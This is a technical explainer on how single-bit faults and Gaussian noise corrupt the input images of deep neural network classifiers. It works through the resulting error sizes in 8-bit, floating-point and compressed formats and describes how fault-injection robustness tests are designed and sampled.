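# Single-Bit Faults and Gaussian Noise in the Input Data of Deep Neural Networks: Accuracy Loss and How Robustness Is Measured

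## Where input data can be damaged before a network reads it

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "bird".

A layer's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled pictures many times and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the network's mistakes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A layer's activations are the values it computes separately for each picture. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on labelled pictures not used in training.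 Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) that researchers judge most classifiers on test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, while classifiers in use often face low-quality or corrupted ones.

Researchers imitate damage to input data in two simple ways. The first is to flip bits, the 0s and 1s in which a computer stores every number, so that a 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. A single-bit fault flips exactly one bit, which changes one number, sometimes by a lot. The second is to add Gaussian noise, an independent random value from a bell-shaped normal distribution, to every pixel value. This changes nearly all the numbers, usually by a little. Both methods are simplifications, and how well they match real damage depends on where it happens between the camera and the prediction.

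### Light on the sensor

Each pixel of a camera sensor converts incoming photons into electrons, and the electronics turn the charge into a voltage and then into a number, with noise entering throughout. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) models the recorded picture as the clean signal plus shot, read, banding and quantisation noise. Shot noise, or photon noise, arises because photons arrive at random. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects 100 electrons on average varies by about 10 from one exposure to the next, and a pixel that collects 10,000 varies by about 100. Read noise comes from the electronics and is present even in complete darkness. Banding appears as faint lines across the picture, and quantisation noise is the rounding error from the final conversion to whole numbers. Heat also adds noise, which the camera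 simulator in *DiffPhysCam* (2025) models as a dark current that builds up in proportion to exposure time.

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, measured how this adds up. They photographed an evenly lit board in pairs, with a phone and two Sony cameras, at many exposure times and sensitivity settings. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other removes the board and leaves only the noise. They then fitted a straight line:

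variance = a × brightness + b

Here a represents the photon noise and b the read noise. For an iPhone 11 Pro at a high sensitivity setting (ISO 3200), the line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.9995).

Most robustness tests use a simpler model, Gaussian noise with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, σ, for every pixel. The approximation is reasonable because read noise is close to Gaussian, and photon noise approaches a Gaussian once enough photons arrive. In *Euclid. Properties and performance of the NISP signal estimator* (2026), a study of an infrared instrument on a space telescope, that threshold is only about 10 electrons per group of readings. Below it, the instrument's Gaussian read noise outweighs the photon noise. For a sensor with less read noise, the approximation would be less accurate in low light. The model is also convenient because σ is its only parameter.

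The bell shape is therefore a fairly good approximation, but σ is not constant. The fitted line above shows that bright areas carry more noise than dark ones, even though the noise is a smaller fraction of their signal. Bhatt and Kaiser reject constant-σ noise as physically unrealistic for this reason.

Noise is also probably not independent between pixels. After the sensor captures an image, the camera's software fills in missing colours, removes noise and compresses the result. *ELVIS* (2025) lists all of these steps as sources of artefacts that are correlated across neighbouring pixels. Bhatt and Kaiser found that the iPhone smoothed flat areas in its supposedly unprocessed files, with no way to turn this off, so the amount of noise depended on the scene's content.

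Tests also add the noise later than a real camera does. *ConwayNet* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which scales a finished picture to values between 0 and 1, adds the noise, clips the results to that range, rounds them back to 8 bits and then prepares them for the network. In a camera, the noise comes first and goes through all of the later processing. Accuracy at a given σ is therefore a controlled stress test, but a weak guide to how well a classifier will work with a particular camera at night.

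### The compressed file

After processing, each pixel has three colour values, each an 8-bit integer from 0 to 255. Cameras seldom save these integers as they are. The common JPEG format splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency coefficients, rounds them, and encodes common values as short bit strings and rare values as long ones.

The file then usually sits in flash memory, which stores data as trapped charge. Flash cells develop errors because repeated writing and erasing thins the insulating layer, charge leaks away over time, and reading the data causes further disturbances (*RARO*, 2025). *STAR* (2025) reports tests on 160 real flash chips in which leakage over time caused up to 48% of all bit errors. Storage devices add error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a few flips. *Bitstream-Corrupted JPEG Images are Restorable*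 (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens when worn cells produce more flips than the code can repair.

JPEG compresses image data into codes of different lengths, so a single wrong bit can make the decoder lose track of where the next code begins. A standard decoder that then meets an invalid code stops, and the rest of the picture is missing. A more tolerant decoder continues and often finds the correct code boundaries again a few blocks later, but two kinds of error can remain. It may have missed a block, which shifts everything after it sideways. JPEG also stores the average level of each block as a difference from the block before, so one wrong difference tints all the blocks that follow.

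In the most widely used encryption mode for phone storage, one flipped bit in the encrypted data corrupts two neighbouring blocks, typically of 128 bits each, after decryption.

Input data can also be damaged in transmission, when a noisy channel flips or loses bits. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *BiNar* that much of the coded data may survive intact even when the decoded picture is badly distorted. Many links guard against such errors with a checksum, a short number computed from the data, which the receiver recomputes on arrival. If the two numbers differ, the sender transmits the data again. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied errors on the links between 1,168 data-centre processors over 855 days. The affected job still finished in 34% of cases, which they credit to checksums and retransmission, and failed in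 the other 66%. Neither outcome gives a classifier a corrupted picture without warning. That requires a link without such a check, or an application, such as live video, that has no time to wait for retransmission.

### The decoded picture in memory

To use the picture, a program decodes it into pixel values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values, or about 1.2 million bits. These values are stored first in main memory (DRAM) and then in small, fast memory on the chip (SRAM).

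A bit flip in stored input data can change a single pixel value, and the classic cause is a particle strike. *When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Shi and colleagues, 2019) names two kinds of particle at ground level, alpha particles from the chip's packaging and cosmic-ray neutrons, which are hard to shield against. A particle that passes through the silicon frees electric charge, and if enough charge collects in one transistor, the stored bit flips. Engineers call this a soft error. It doesn't damage the hardware, and the next write to that cell corrects it.

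AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* reports how often memory bits flip in the company's programmable chips, measured in FIT (failures per billion hours). On-chip memory in a 90-nanometre generation had 484 FIT per megabit, compared with 15 in the 16- and 7-nanometre generations. At 15 FIT per megabit, a buffer that always holds one 224 × 224 image would have about 18 flips per billion hours, or one in roughly 6,300 years. A million such buffers running continuously would have about 160 flips a year in total.

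The rate of flips per bit has fallen with each chip generation, but *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* (Chatterjee, 2020) explains that chips now hold so many more bits that the total per chip has stayed about level, and systems use more chips. According to *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues), the strictest level of the road-vehicle safety standard allows the whole chip that runs the network fewer than 10 FIT. The raw flips in one unprotected picture buffer would exceed that limit, although many would be harmless because the error disappears inside the network (masking).

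Error rates in main memory can be much higher. *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, a 2009 study of Google's servers, reported 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit. Most were hard errors, caused by permanent defects, and more than 8% of memory modules had errors in a given year, so the average is a poor guide to the error rate of a healthy module. Error correction hides most of the remaining errors. On the data-centre processors that Cui and colleagues studied, the hardware repairs single-bit memory errors automatically without logging them.

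Bit flips in an input are very rare in normal operation, but they become common when engineers accept them in return for energy or speed. Chips use less energy at lower supply voltage, but below a certain point memory cells begin to fail, and the failure rate grows exponentially as the voltage drops further. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) describes this rate by p, the probability that any given bit flips. A network that tolerated p = 1% would cut the energy use of on-chip memory by roughly 30%. At that rate, our 224 × 224 picture would contain about 12,000 flips, and about one pixel value in 13 would be wrong. Standard error correction, which repairs one flip per 64-bit word, would not be enough, because 13.5% of words would have two or more. *EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa and colleagues, 2019) makes the same trade-off in main memory, with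 lower voltage and shorter access times.

An attacker can also cause bit flips. Stutz and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers lowered a chip's voltage, or used software to flip chosen bits in main memory. Anyone with access to the image file can also edit it directly.

Impulse noise and single-bit flips, two common test models, only loosely match the damage that input data can suffer before a network reads it. Hendrycks and Dietterich include impulse noise in their benchmark and say bit errors can cause it. Impulse noise sets a random share of values to the minimum or maximum, whereas a real bit flip changes a value by an amount that depends on which bit it hits. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre processor, and single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events.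 Those faults corrupt results during computation, so the finding applies more to activations than to stored images.

### From pixel values to class scores

Before the first layer, a program normalises the picture by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a constant. The results are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the picture now takes up about 4.8 million bits, four times as many as before. A bit flip can also do more harm in this format, because some of the bits set the power of two that scales the number.

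Then the first layer reads the numbers. Each of its outputs is a sum of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the x's are input values, the w's are weights and b is one more learned number. If an error δ hits the input x₁, the sum changes by w₁δ. If the same error hits the weight w₁, the sum changes by δx₁. On paper the two look alike.

In practice, input faults and weight faults have very different effects. Most vision networks begin with a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture. A damaged pixel affects only the sums for which the grid covers it, while a damaged weight in that grid affects the sum at every position. More importantly, an input fault normally affects a single prediction, because the next picture overwrites the damaged one. A damaged weight stays in memory and enters every later prediction until someone reloads or repairs it, though many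 of those predictions may still be correct. An activation fault, like an input fault, lasts for one prediction, but it starts partway through the network.

Weights also take up far more memory than the input, so more of their bits are likely to flip. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights occupies 320 megabits, while the 8-bit picture occupies 1.2 megabits. At AMD's rate of 15 FIT per megabit, the weights would have about 4,800 flips per billion hours and the picture 18.

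Low-voltage faults make this distinction less clear. Weak cells have fixed locations on a given chip, so an image buffer that contains some of them will damage successive images at the same positions.

Researchers have concentrated on faults in weights. Yan and colleagues flip bits only in stored network parameters. Stutz and colleagues did the same in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) and added inputs and activations in a 2021 paper. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), which deals with errors during computation, assumes that the input is correct, that error correction protects the memory, and that at most one fault occurs per run.

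The term "input" can also be confusing. Koppula and colleagues test errors in "input feature maps", meaning the data going into any layer. For the first layer this is the picture, but for every later layer it is the previous layer's activations. A result about "inputs" in the hardware literature may therefore have little to do with damaged pictures.

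## How large an error one flipped bit makes

The size of the error depends on how the computer is storing the picture when the bit flips. In 8-bit pixel values, one flip can change a pixel by a single brightness level out of 255. In the floating-point numbers that the first layer reads, it can turn a pixel into a number with 39 digits. In a compressed file, it can garble a long stretch of the picture.

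### 8-bit pixels

In an 8-bit pixel value, bit k adds 2^k levels when it is 1, from 1 level for bit 0, the least significant bit, to 128 for bit 7, the most significant. Flipping bit k therefore changes the value by exactly 2^k levels, raising it if the bit was 0 and lowering it if the bit was 1.

A fairly dark pixel with the value 100 is stored as 01100100 in binary (64 + 32 + 4). Flipping bit 7 raises the value to 228, which is close to white. Flipping bit 6 lowers it to 36, and flipping bit 0 raises it to 101, a difference too small to see.

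Before the first layer, the program divides each value by 255, subtracts a mean, and divides by a normalisation constant. Subtracting the mean shifts the clean and damaged values equally, so only the two divisions affect the size of the error. The normalisation constant is often 0.5. For red values in pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it is usually 0.229.

| Flipped bit | 100 becomes | Error on a 0 to 1 scale | Error after dividing by 0.5 | Error after dividing by 0.229 |
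|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 228 | +0.502 | +1.004 | +2.192 |
| 6 | 36 | −0.251 | −0.502 | −1.096 |
| 5 | 68 | −0.125 | −0.251 | −0.548 |
| 4 | 116 | +0.063 | +0.125 | +0.274 |
| 3 | 108 | +0.031 | +0.063 | +0.137 |
| 2 | 96 | −0.016 | −0.031 | −0.068 |
| 1 | 102 | +0.008 | +0.016 | +0.034 |
| 0 | 101 | +0.004 | +0.008 | +0.017 |

The smaller constant more than doubles every error, but it scales the clean values by the same factor, so a flip of bit 7 always changes a value by about half the full range of the input. The constant can still affect how strongly a network reacts to noise. The damaged value always lies between 0 and 255, so a program that checks only for impossible pixel values cannot detect the error.

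### The noise level that matches a flip rate

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected squared error for integer weights when every bit flips independently with probability p. The same argument applies to pixels with one small change.

Bit k contributes an error of ±2^k with probability p and no error otherwise, so the variance of its contribution is p(1 − p)4^k. The eight contributions are independent, so their variances add up:

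variance = p(1 − p)(4⁸ − 1)/3 = 21,845 p(1 − p)

Flips also shift the average value. A dark pixel has mostly 0s to flip and tends to get brighter, while a bright pixel tends to get darker. For a pixel with value v, the average shift is p(255 − 2v). (Bacellar and colleagues have a slightly different expression here because weights can be negative.) The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this shift:

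mean squared error = 21,845 p(1 − p) + p²(255 − 2v)²

The second term is small when p is small. At p = 1%, it adds at most 6.5 to a variance of 216. The mean squared error is therefore about 21,845p, and it is exactly 21,845p when pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255. Bit 7 causes 75% of this error, bits 7 and 6 together cause 94%, and the four lowest bits together cause 0.4%.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a mean squared error of σ². Setting the two equal gives the matching noise level:

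σ = √(21,845p) levels, or about 0.58√p on a 0 to 1 scale

| Bit error rate p | Matching σ in levels | Matching σ on a 0 to 1 scale | Damaged values in a 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.006 | about 120 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 0.018 | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 14.8 | 0.058 | about 11,600 |
| 10% | 46.7 | 0.18 | about 85,700 |

Noise with σ = 0.1 matches a bit error rate of about 3%. One bit flip at a random position in a 224 × 224 picture, averaged over all 150,528 values, matches noise with σ of about 0.13 levels. That is less than the error of about 0.29 levels caused by rounding the original brightness to whole numbers.

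Bit flips cause a few large errors, whereas Gaussian noise with the same mean squared error causes many small ones. At p = 0.1%, flips leave more than 99% of the values in the picture intact, but about 300 values are off by 64 levels or more. Gaussian noise with σ = 4.7 levels changes about 91% of the values after rounding, nearly all of them by less than 15 levels. Gaussian noise in practice never produces an error of 64 levels, which would be a deviation of almost 14σ.

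Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the error divided by the square of the average squared error. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3 at any σ. For flips in 8-bit pixels, kurtosis is about 0.6/p, where p is the probability that each bit flips, or about 600 at p = 0.1%.

The first layer therefore receives very different inputs in the two cases. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours reads 27 values at each position. At p = 0.1%, about 81% of positions contain no flip, and many of the others contain a single large error. With Gaussian noise, every position has a small error. A network may lose different amounts of accuracy in the two cases, so the matching σ measures only how much error energy enters the network.

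The formula also assumes that flips are independent. Bacellar and colleagues call this a first-order model, suited to isolated upsets in memory, and warn that stuck cells, failed word lines and bursts produce correlated errors, which would add terms to the formula. In a stored picture, a failed word line could damage a run of neighbouring pixels, and the average error would give little information about where the damage is.

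Results for weights do not carry over directly to pixels, even when both use 8 bits. Stutz and colleagues found that flipping the top bit of a quantised weight causes an error of half the quantisation range, the interval that the 8-bit codes cover. The fraction is the same for a pixel, but a pixel's range is fixed, whereas an engineer can narrow the range for each layer of weights and so shrink the errors. Most weights are also small compared with the largest ones, which set the range. At p = 1%, Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-error ratio of −0.65 dB in weights, so the errors had more power than the weights. For evenly spread pixel values, the ratio at the same rate is about 20 dB, so the errors have about 1% as much power as the picture.

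### Floating-point inputs

After normalisation, the picture usually consists of 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that works like scientific notation in base two. One bit s gives the sign, eight exponent bits hold a whole number e from 0 to 255, and 23 fraction bits hold the binary digits f that follow a leading 1:

x = (−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(e − 127)

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Its possible errors range from invisible to astronomical:

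| Flipped bit of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

*Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (Lowery, 2013) gives the general rules for 64-bit numbers, which also hold for 32-bit numbers. A sign flip causes an error twice the size of the original value. A flip of the k-th fraction bit, counted from the top, changes the value by at most a fraction 2^−k of itself, so never by more than half. An exponent flip multiplies or divides the number by 2 for the lowest exponent bit, and the factor is squared for each higher bit (4, 16, 256 and so on), reaching 2¹²⁸ for the top bit of an 8-bit exponent.

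The size of the error from an exponent flip depends on the flip's direction. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeGuard* that a flip from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, possibly without useful limit, while a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it towards zero and so causes an error no larger than the number itself. In 0.5, six of the eight exponent bits are 1s, so a flip in any of those makes the value smaller. Most flips in this format cause smaller errors than flips in an 8-bit pixel. For the value 0.5, 17 of the 32 possible flips cause an error smaller than one pixel level. Almost all the danger comes from flips in the top exponent bit.

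Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller (2013), in *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance*, found the same pattern in dot products, the multiply-and-add operation that network layers use. They drew random vectors of 64-bit numbers and counted how many single-bit flips changed the result by more than 1. When the values were between 0 and 1, only a flip of the top exponent bit could do this, a chance of 1 in 64. When large and small values were mixed, the chance rose to roughly one in two. Numbers of 2 or more have a stored exponent that starts with a 1 followed mostly by 0s, and flipping any of those 0s makes the number much larger.

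Some flips turn a number into infinity or "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as zero divided by zero. The format reserves the exponent 255, which is eight 1s, for these values. With this exponent, a fraction of zero means infinity and any other fraction means NaN. The number 1.5 is 1.5 × 2⁰, so its stored exponent is 127, or 01111111. Flipping the top exponent bit changes this to 11111111, and because the fraction of 1.5 is not zero, the value becomes NaN. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity and 2.0, whose stored exponent is 10000000, into zero.

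A single NaN pixel value makes every sum that includes it NaN, so it corrupts every first-layer output computed from that pixel. An infinite pixel value often produces NaN too, because infinity minus infinity and infinity times zero are both NaN.

The number of pixels that become infinite or NaN when the top exponent bit flips depends on normalisation. Subtracting a mean of 0.5 and dividing by 0.5 gives inputs from −1 to 1. Only pure black and pure white then have a size of exactly 1 and become infinite. Every other value becomes a finite number, which is huge unless the original value was very close to zero. The usual ImageNet values for red, a mean of 0.485 and a divisor of 0.229, give inputs from about −2.1 to 2.2. Of the 256 possible red levels, 117 then have a size between 1 and 2 and become NaN, another 117 become huge finite numbers, and 22 shrink to almost nothing.

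A random bit flip is much more likely to turn one of these pixels into NaN than a floating-point number in general. Lowery assumed that every ordinary 64-bit number is equally likely and found that a random flip produces NaN in about 1 case in 12,000. The same assumption for 32-bit numbers gives about 1 in 1,000. For evenly spread red levels under ImageNet normalisation, the rate is about 1 in 70.

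A study of network parameters shows why NaN should be treated separately from very large numbers. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) flipped single bits in the parameters of networks that assign a class to every pixel of a road scene. Flips in the fraction bits caused a negligible number of errors. Flips of the top exponent bit changed an average of 35.45% of the predicted labels in a network with the common ReLU function, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The average was 17.85% in a network with the sigmoid function, which squeezes every activation into the range from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the errors in the sigmoid network came from parameters between 1 and 2 in magnitude, which the flip had turned into NaN. Sigmoid limits a huge number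 to 1 but leaves NaN unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to a damaged input, although the study did not test inputs.

No Gaussian σ usefully matches bit flips in floating-point inputs. For the value 0.5, the expected squared error is about 3 × 10⁷⁶ times p, the probability that each bit flips, because flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Even at one flip per billion bits, the equivalent noise would have a σ of more than 10³³, although almost every copy of the number would be intact. Bacellar and colleagues leave infinities and NaN out of their floating-point formula because the average is undefined when they are included. Reports of error rates for floating-point inputs therefore need to include the positions of the flipped bits or a direct measurement of accuracy.

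### 16-bit and 8-bit number formats

Many chips now use shorter formats to save memory and time. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, while bfloat16 keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and has only seven fraction bits. Two 8-bit floating-point formats, E5M2 and E4M3, are named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction).

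| Format | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit | 1.5 after the same flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | NaN |
| bfloat16 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | NaN |
| float16 | 32,768 | NaN |
| E5M2 | 32,768 | NaN |
| E4M3 | 128 | 384 |

Measurements on language models agree with this arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports tests that flipped bits in these models' computations while they processed a prompt. In one test with float16, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 62.79% after a flip of the top exponent bit and between 80.46% and 92.89% after flips elsewhere. Bfloat16 was more vulnerable because its exponent field is larger. These faults were in intermediate values, so the results show which bits are dangerous but not how much accuracy a model would lose from a damaged input image.

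More is known about which bits can flip with little harm. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image, text and speech models, mainly by damaging intermediate values. They flipped the same bit position in every number in a block of data, which is a far harsher test than a single fault. The six lowest fraction bits of float16, the four lowest of bfloat16 and the 15 lowest of the 32-bit format could flip without lowering task performance by more than about 1%. A flip in one of these bits changes a number by at most about 3%, 6% and 0.2% respectively. The limits are conservative because they come from image-generating models, the most sensitive group. Vision classifiers tolerated flips in more bits.

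Networks that compute with 8-bit integers also need an 8-bit input. The program usually represents each real value x by an integer q and recovers it as x = S(q − Z), where all values share the scale S and the offset Z. A flip of bit k in q changes x by 2^k × S, so the error has the same limits as in an ordinary pixel. A flip in S or Z can do more damage because it affects every value. Bacellar and colleagues show for weights that a flip in Z shifts all the values in a layer and a flip in S rescales them, and the same would happen to an input image.

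A random flip rarely hits S or Z. If S takes 32 bits and Z takes 8, they account for 40 of the roughly 1.2 million bits that describe a 224 × 224 input, or about 1 in 30,000. A flip in S can be as harmful as one in a floating-point input, because S is itself a floating-point number.

### Compressed files

In a compressed file, the damage from a flip can spread beyond one pixel value, because a JPEG decoder can misplace the boundaries between codes. Liu and colleagues trace an example in which the first three bits of a block are wrong. The decoder reads the bits of an extra block before it finds the correct boundaries again, two blocks later. Every later block then sits one place too far left and has the same colour error.

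Liu and colleagues' decoder continues where a standard one would stop. It checks for codes that are not in the file's code table and for blocks with more than 64 coefficients. When it finds either, it discards the unit it was decoding and starts again one bit later, as often as necessary.

Other flips make the file unreadable. The start of a JPEG file holds the tables that the decoder needs for the whole picture. Marker codes within the file begin with a byte of eight 1s, so a flip can create a false marker or destroy a real one.

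File formats can limit how far an error spreads. *On the Security of Bitstream-level JPEG Encryption with Restart Markers* (2024) explains that an error in a block's average level continues to the end of the image data unless the file has optional restart markers at regular intervals to stop it. The newer JPEG XL format codes parts of the picture independently, so an error in the fine detail stays local. According to *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025), a decoder can also detect most errors, because it has the expected length of each part in advance, and can then draw the damaged area from a coarser version of the image.

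Researchers usually score the decoded picture by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error), in decibels. A higher PSNR means a smaller error. By the pixel formula above, flips in plain 8-bit pixels at p = 0.01% give a PSNR of about 45 dB. Replacing the whole picture with flat grey gives about 11 dB if pixel values are evenly spread.

Liu and colleagues encrypted JPEG files of street scenes, then flipped bits at a rate of one per 100,000. The encryption made each flip do more damage. Their error-tolerant decoder recovered complete pictures, but with a PSNR of only about 12.4 dB. Correcting the shifted positions and colours raised this to 14.3 dB. They then added the thumbnail that cameras usually store in the file's header, and a neural network restored the pictures to between 38.9 and 42.1 dB.

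For pictures of 1024 × 512 pixels, simply enlarging the thumbnail gave a PSNR of 29.8 dB, about 10 dB less than the full method, so the damaged data still held much of the fine detail. But the method depends on an intact thumbnail. When Li and colleagues tested it on files that had none, it had to use a shrunken copy of the damaged picture instead, and the PSNR rose only from 12.61 to 12.63 dB. Their own method, which reads the damaged file directly, reached 15.86 dB, still far from a faithful picture.

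Vaisman, Pomerants and Lapid (2026) compared eight image compression methods in *On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors*. They flipped bits in the compressed files independently at each error rate, with ten trials per picture, and recorded the PSNR and the share of files that the decoder could not read. The results below cover 24 standard test photographs, cropped to 512 × 512 pixels. The column of expected flips is based on the size of each file.

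| Method | Expected flips per file at p = 0.01% | PSNR at p = 0.01% | Unreadable at p = 0.01% | PSNR at p = 0.1% | Unreadable at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 26 | 9.2 dB | 0.8% | 7.8 dB | 20.8% |
| BPG | 13 | 10.4 dB | 2.1% | 9.3 dB | 15.8% |
| ILLM | 2 | 17.4 dB | 7.1% | 10.1 dB | 61.7% |
| StableCodec | 1 | 19.1 dB | 0.4% | 13.2 dB | 10.8% |
| DDCM | 3 | 20.5 dB | 0% | 16.7 dB | 0% |
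| Turbo-DDCM | 3 | 21.7 dB | 0.4% | 14.3 dB | 2.9% |
| Robust Turbo-DDCM | 3 | 24.1 dB | 0% | 22.6 dB | 0% |

BPG is a conventional format based on video compression, and ILLM and StableCodec are neural networks trained to compress pictures. The DDCM methods use an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The compressed file lists which noise patterns to add at each step to steer the generator towards the original picture.

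At p = 0.01%, JPEG images had a lower PSNR than a flat grey image. Each compressed file contained about 26 flips, while the same picture stored as plain pixels would have had about 630 flips and a PSNR of about 45 dB. Compression lowers quality somewhat even without flips, but far too little to explain the gap. The true results are also somewhat worse than the PSNR columns show, because Vaisman and colleagues left unreadable files out of the averages.

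The comparison between methods is harder to interpret because a JPEG file in this test was about ten times the size of a DDCM file, so it received about ten times as many flips. That is a fair test for pictures sent over a noisy link, since smaller files have fewer bits that can flip, but it does not show how well each method copes with the same number of flips. Vaisman and colleagues also note that JPEG, BPG, ILLM and StableCodec use variable-length codes or similar schemes that make them more sensitive to flips, while the DDCM methods do not.

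The two Turbo-DDCM versions give a cleaner comparison, because their files are about the same size. The original stores a whole set of noise patterns as a single number. With eight patterns to choose from and three to pick, the number 0 stands for patterns 0, 1 and 2. Flipping the top bit turns it into 32, which stands for patterns 1, 4 and 7, so one flip can change several patterns at once. The robust version stores each pattern's number separately, so a flip replaces only one pattern. It has room for 73 patterns per step instead of 114 and loses a little quality on undamaged files, but at p = 0.1% its PSNR was 8.3 dB higher than the original's.

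Neither Liu and colleagues nor Vaisman and colleagues ran a classifier on the damaged pictures, and PSNR is only a rough guide to how well one would classify them. A picture that has shifted by eight pixels scores badly even though its objects are still easy to recognise. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing how DINO, a general-purpose vision network, represents the damaged and the clean pictures. The average similarity was 0.47, where identical pictures score 1. That average covers both flipped and missing data, in files with damage in a quarter to all of their length.

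## How robustness to bit flips and noise is tested and scored

PSNR is only a rough guide to accuracy, so researchers also test networks directly. They damage data on purpose, run a network on it and count the mistakes. When the damage is flipped bits, engineers call this fault injection.

### A fault-injection test, step by step

The tester first runs the network on undamaged test pictures and records every predicted label (the "golden run"). The tester also decides which stored bits a fault may hit. For input damage, these could be the 8-bit pixel values, the 32-bit numbers after normalisation or the bytes of the compressed file. A single trial then has five steps:

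1. Choose a picture, one of its stored values and a bit position at random.
2. Flip that bit.
3. Run the network on the damaged picture.
4. Compare the new label with the one from the golden run, and check for infinities and NaN.
5. Restore the picture and start again.

The failure rate is the share of trials in which the label changed. Multiplying it by the rate of bit flips in real memory gives the expected rate of changed labels. For an image buffer with 18 flips per billion hours, a hypothetical failure rate of 1% would mean 0.18 changed labels per billion hours.

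Testing a bit error rate p means flipping many bits at once. Emonds, Xi and Fröning (2024), in *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, generate a random pattern of 0s and 1s with the same shape as the data and flip every bit where the pattern has a 1. They use separate patterns for flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, so the two directions can have different probabilities. In their tests, they flipped bits in the activations with equal probability in both directions.

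Faults in weights need a different kind of trial, because a damaged weight affects every later prediction. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) flips one bit of a weight and then runs the network on many images. Those images together count as only one sampled flip, whereas an input test can draw a new flip for every image.

Software can inject faults on any computer, even before the chip that will run the network exists. Particle-beam tests are more realistic but need special facilities, and detailed simulations of a chip's circuits take much longer. For stored pictures, software injection matches real faults fairly closely, since a bit flip in a pixel buffer changes a number. But it misses bursts and stuck cells unless the tester models them.

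### How many trials a test needs

The 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels, contain about 60 billion pixel bits, so nobody can test every possible single-bit fault. Testers draw a random sample instead. The standard formula for its size is

n = z² × f(1 − f) / E²

Here f is the true failure rate, E is the margin of error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%, 2.576 for 99%). Because f is unknown in advance, testers use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 trials. At 99% confidence, n is about 16,600.

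The formula assumes that there are many more possible faults than trials. With only N possible faults, the tester needs fewer:

n = N / (1 + E²(N − 1) / (z² × f(1 − f)))

A 32 × 32 colour picture has 24,576 pixel bits, so 6,906 trials are enough. Testing every bit would take less than four times as long and would leave no sampling error.

A 1-point margin of error is of little use when failures are rare. If one flip in 10,000 changes the label, 9,604 trials will produce about one failure on average and have a 38% chance of producing none. If none fail, a tester can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 0.03%. Measuring a failure rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 trials.

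Random sampling also wastes trials when only a few bits matter. In a 32-bit input, almost all the risk comes from the top exponent bit, and only about 300 of 9,604 random flips would hit it. The full sample is enough to estimate the average failure rate over all bits, but the estimate for the top exponent bit would have a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. Testers can instead sample each bit position separately and weight the results by how often each position occurs. At 9,604 trials per position, that takes 76,832 trials for 8-bit pixels and 307,328 for 32-bit inputs.

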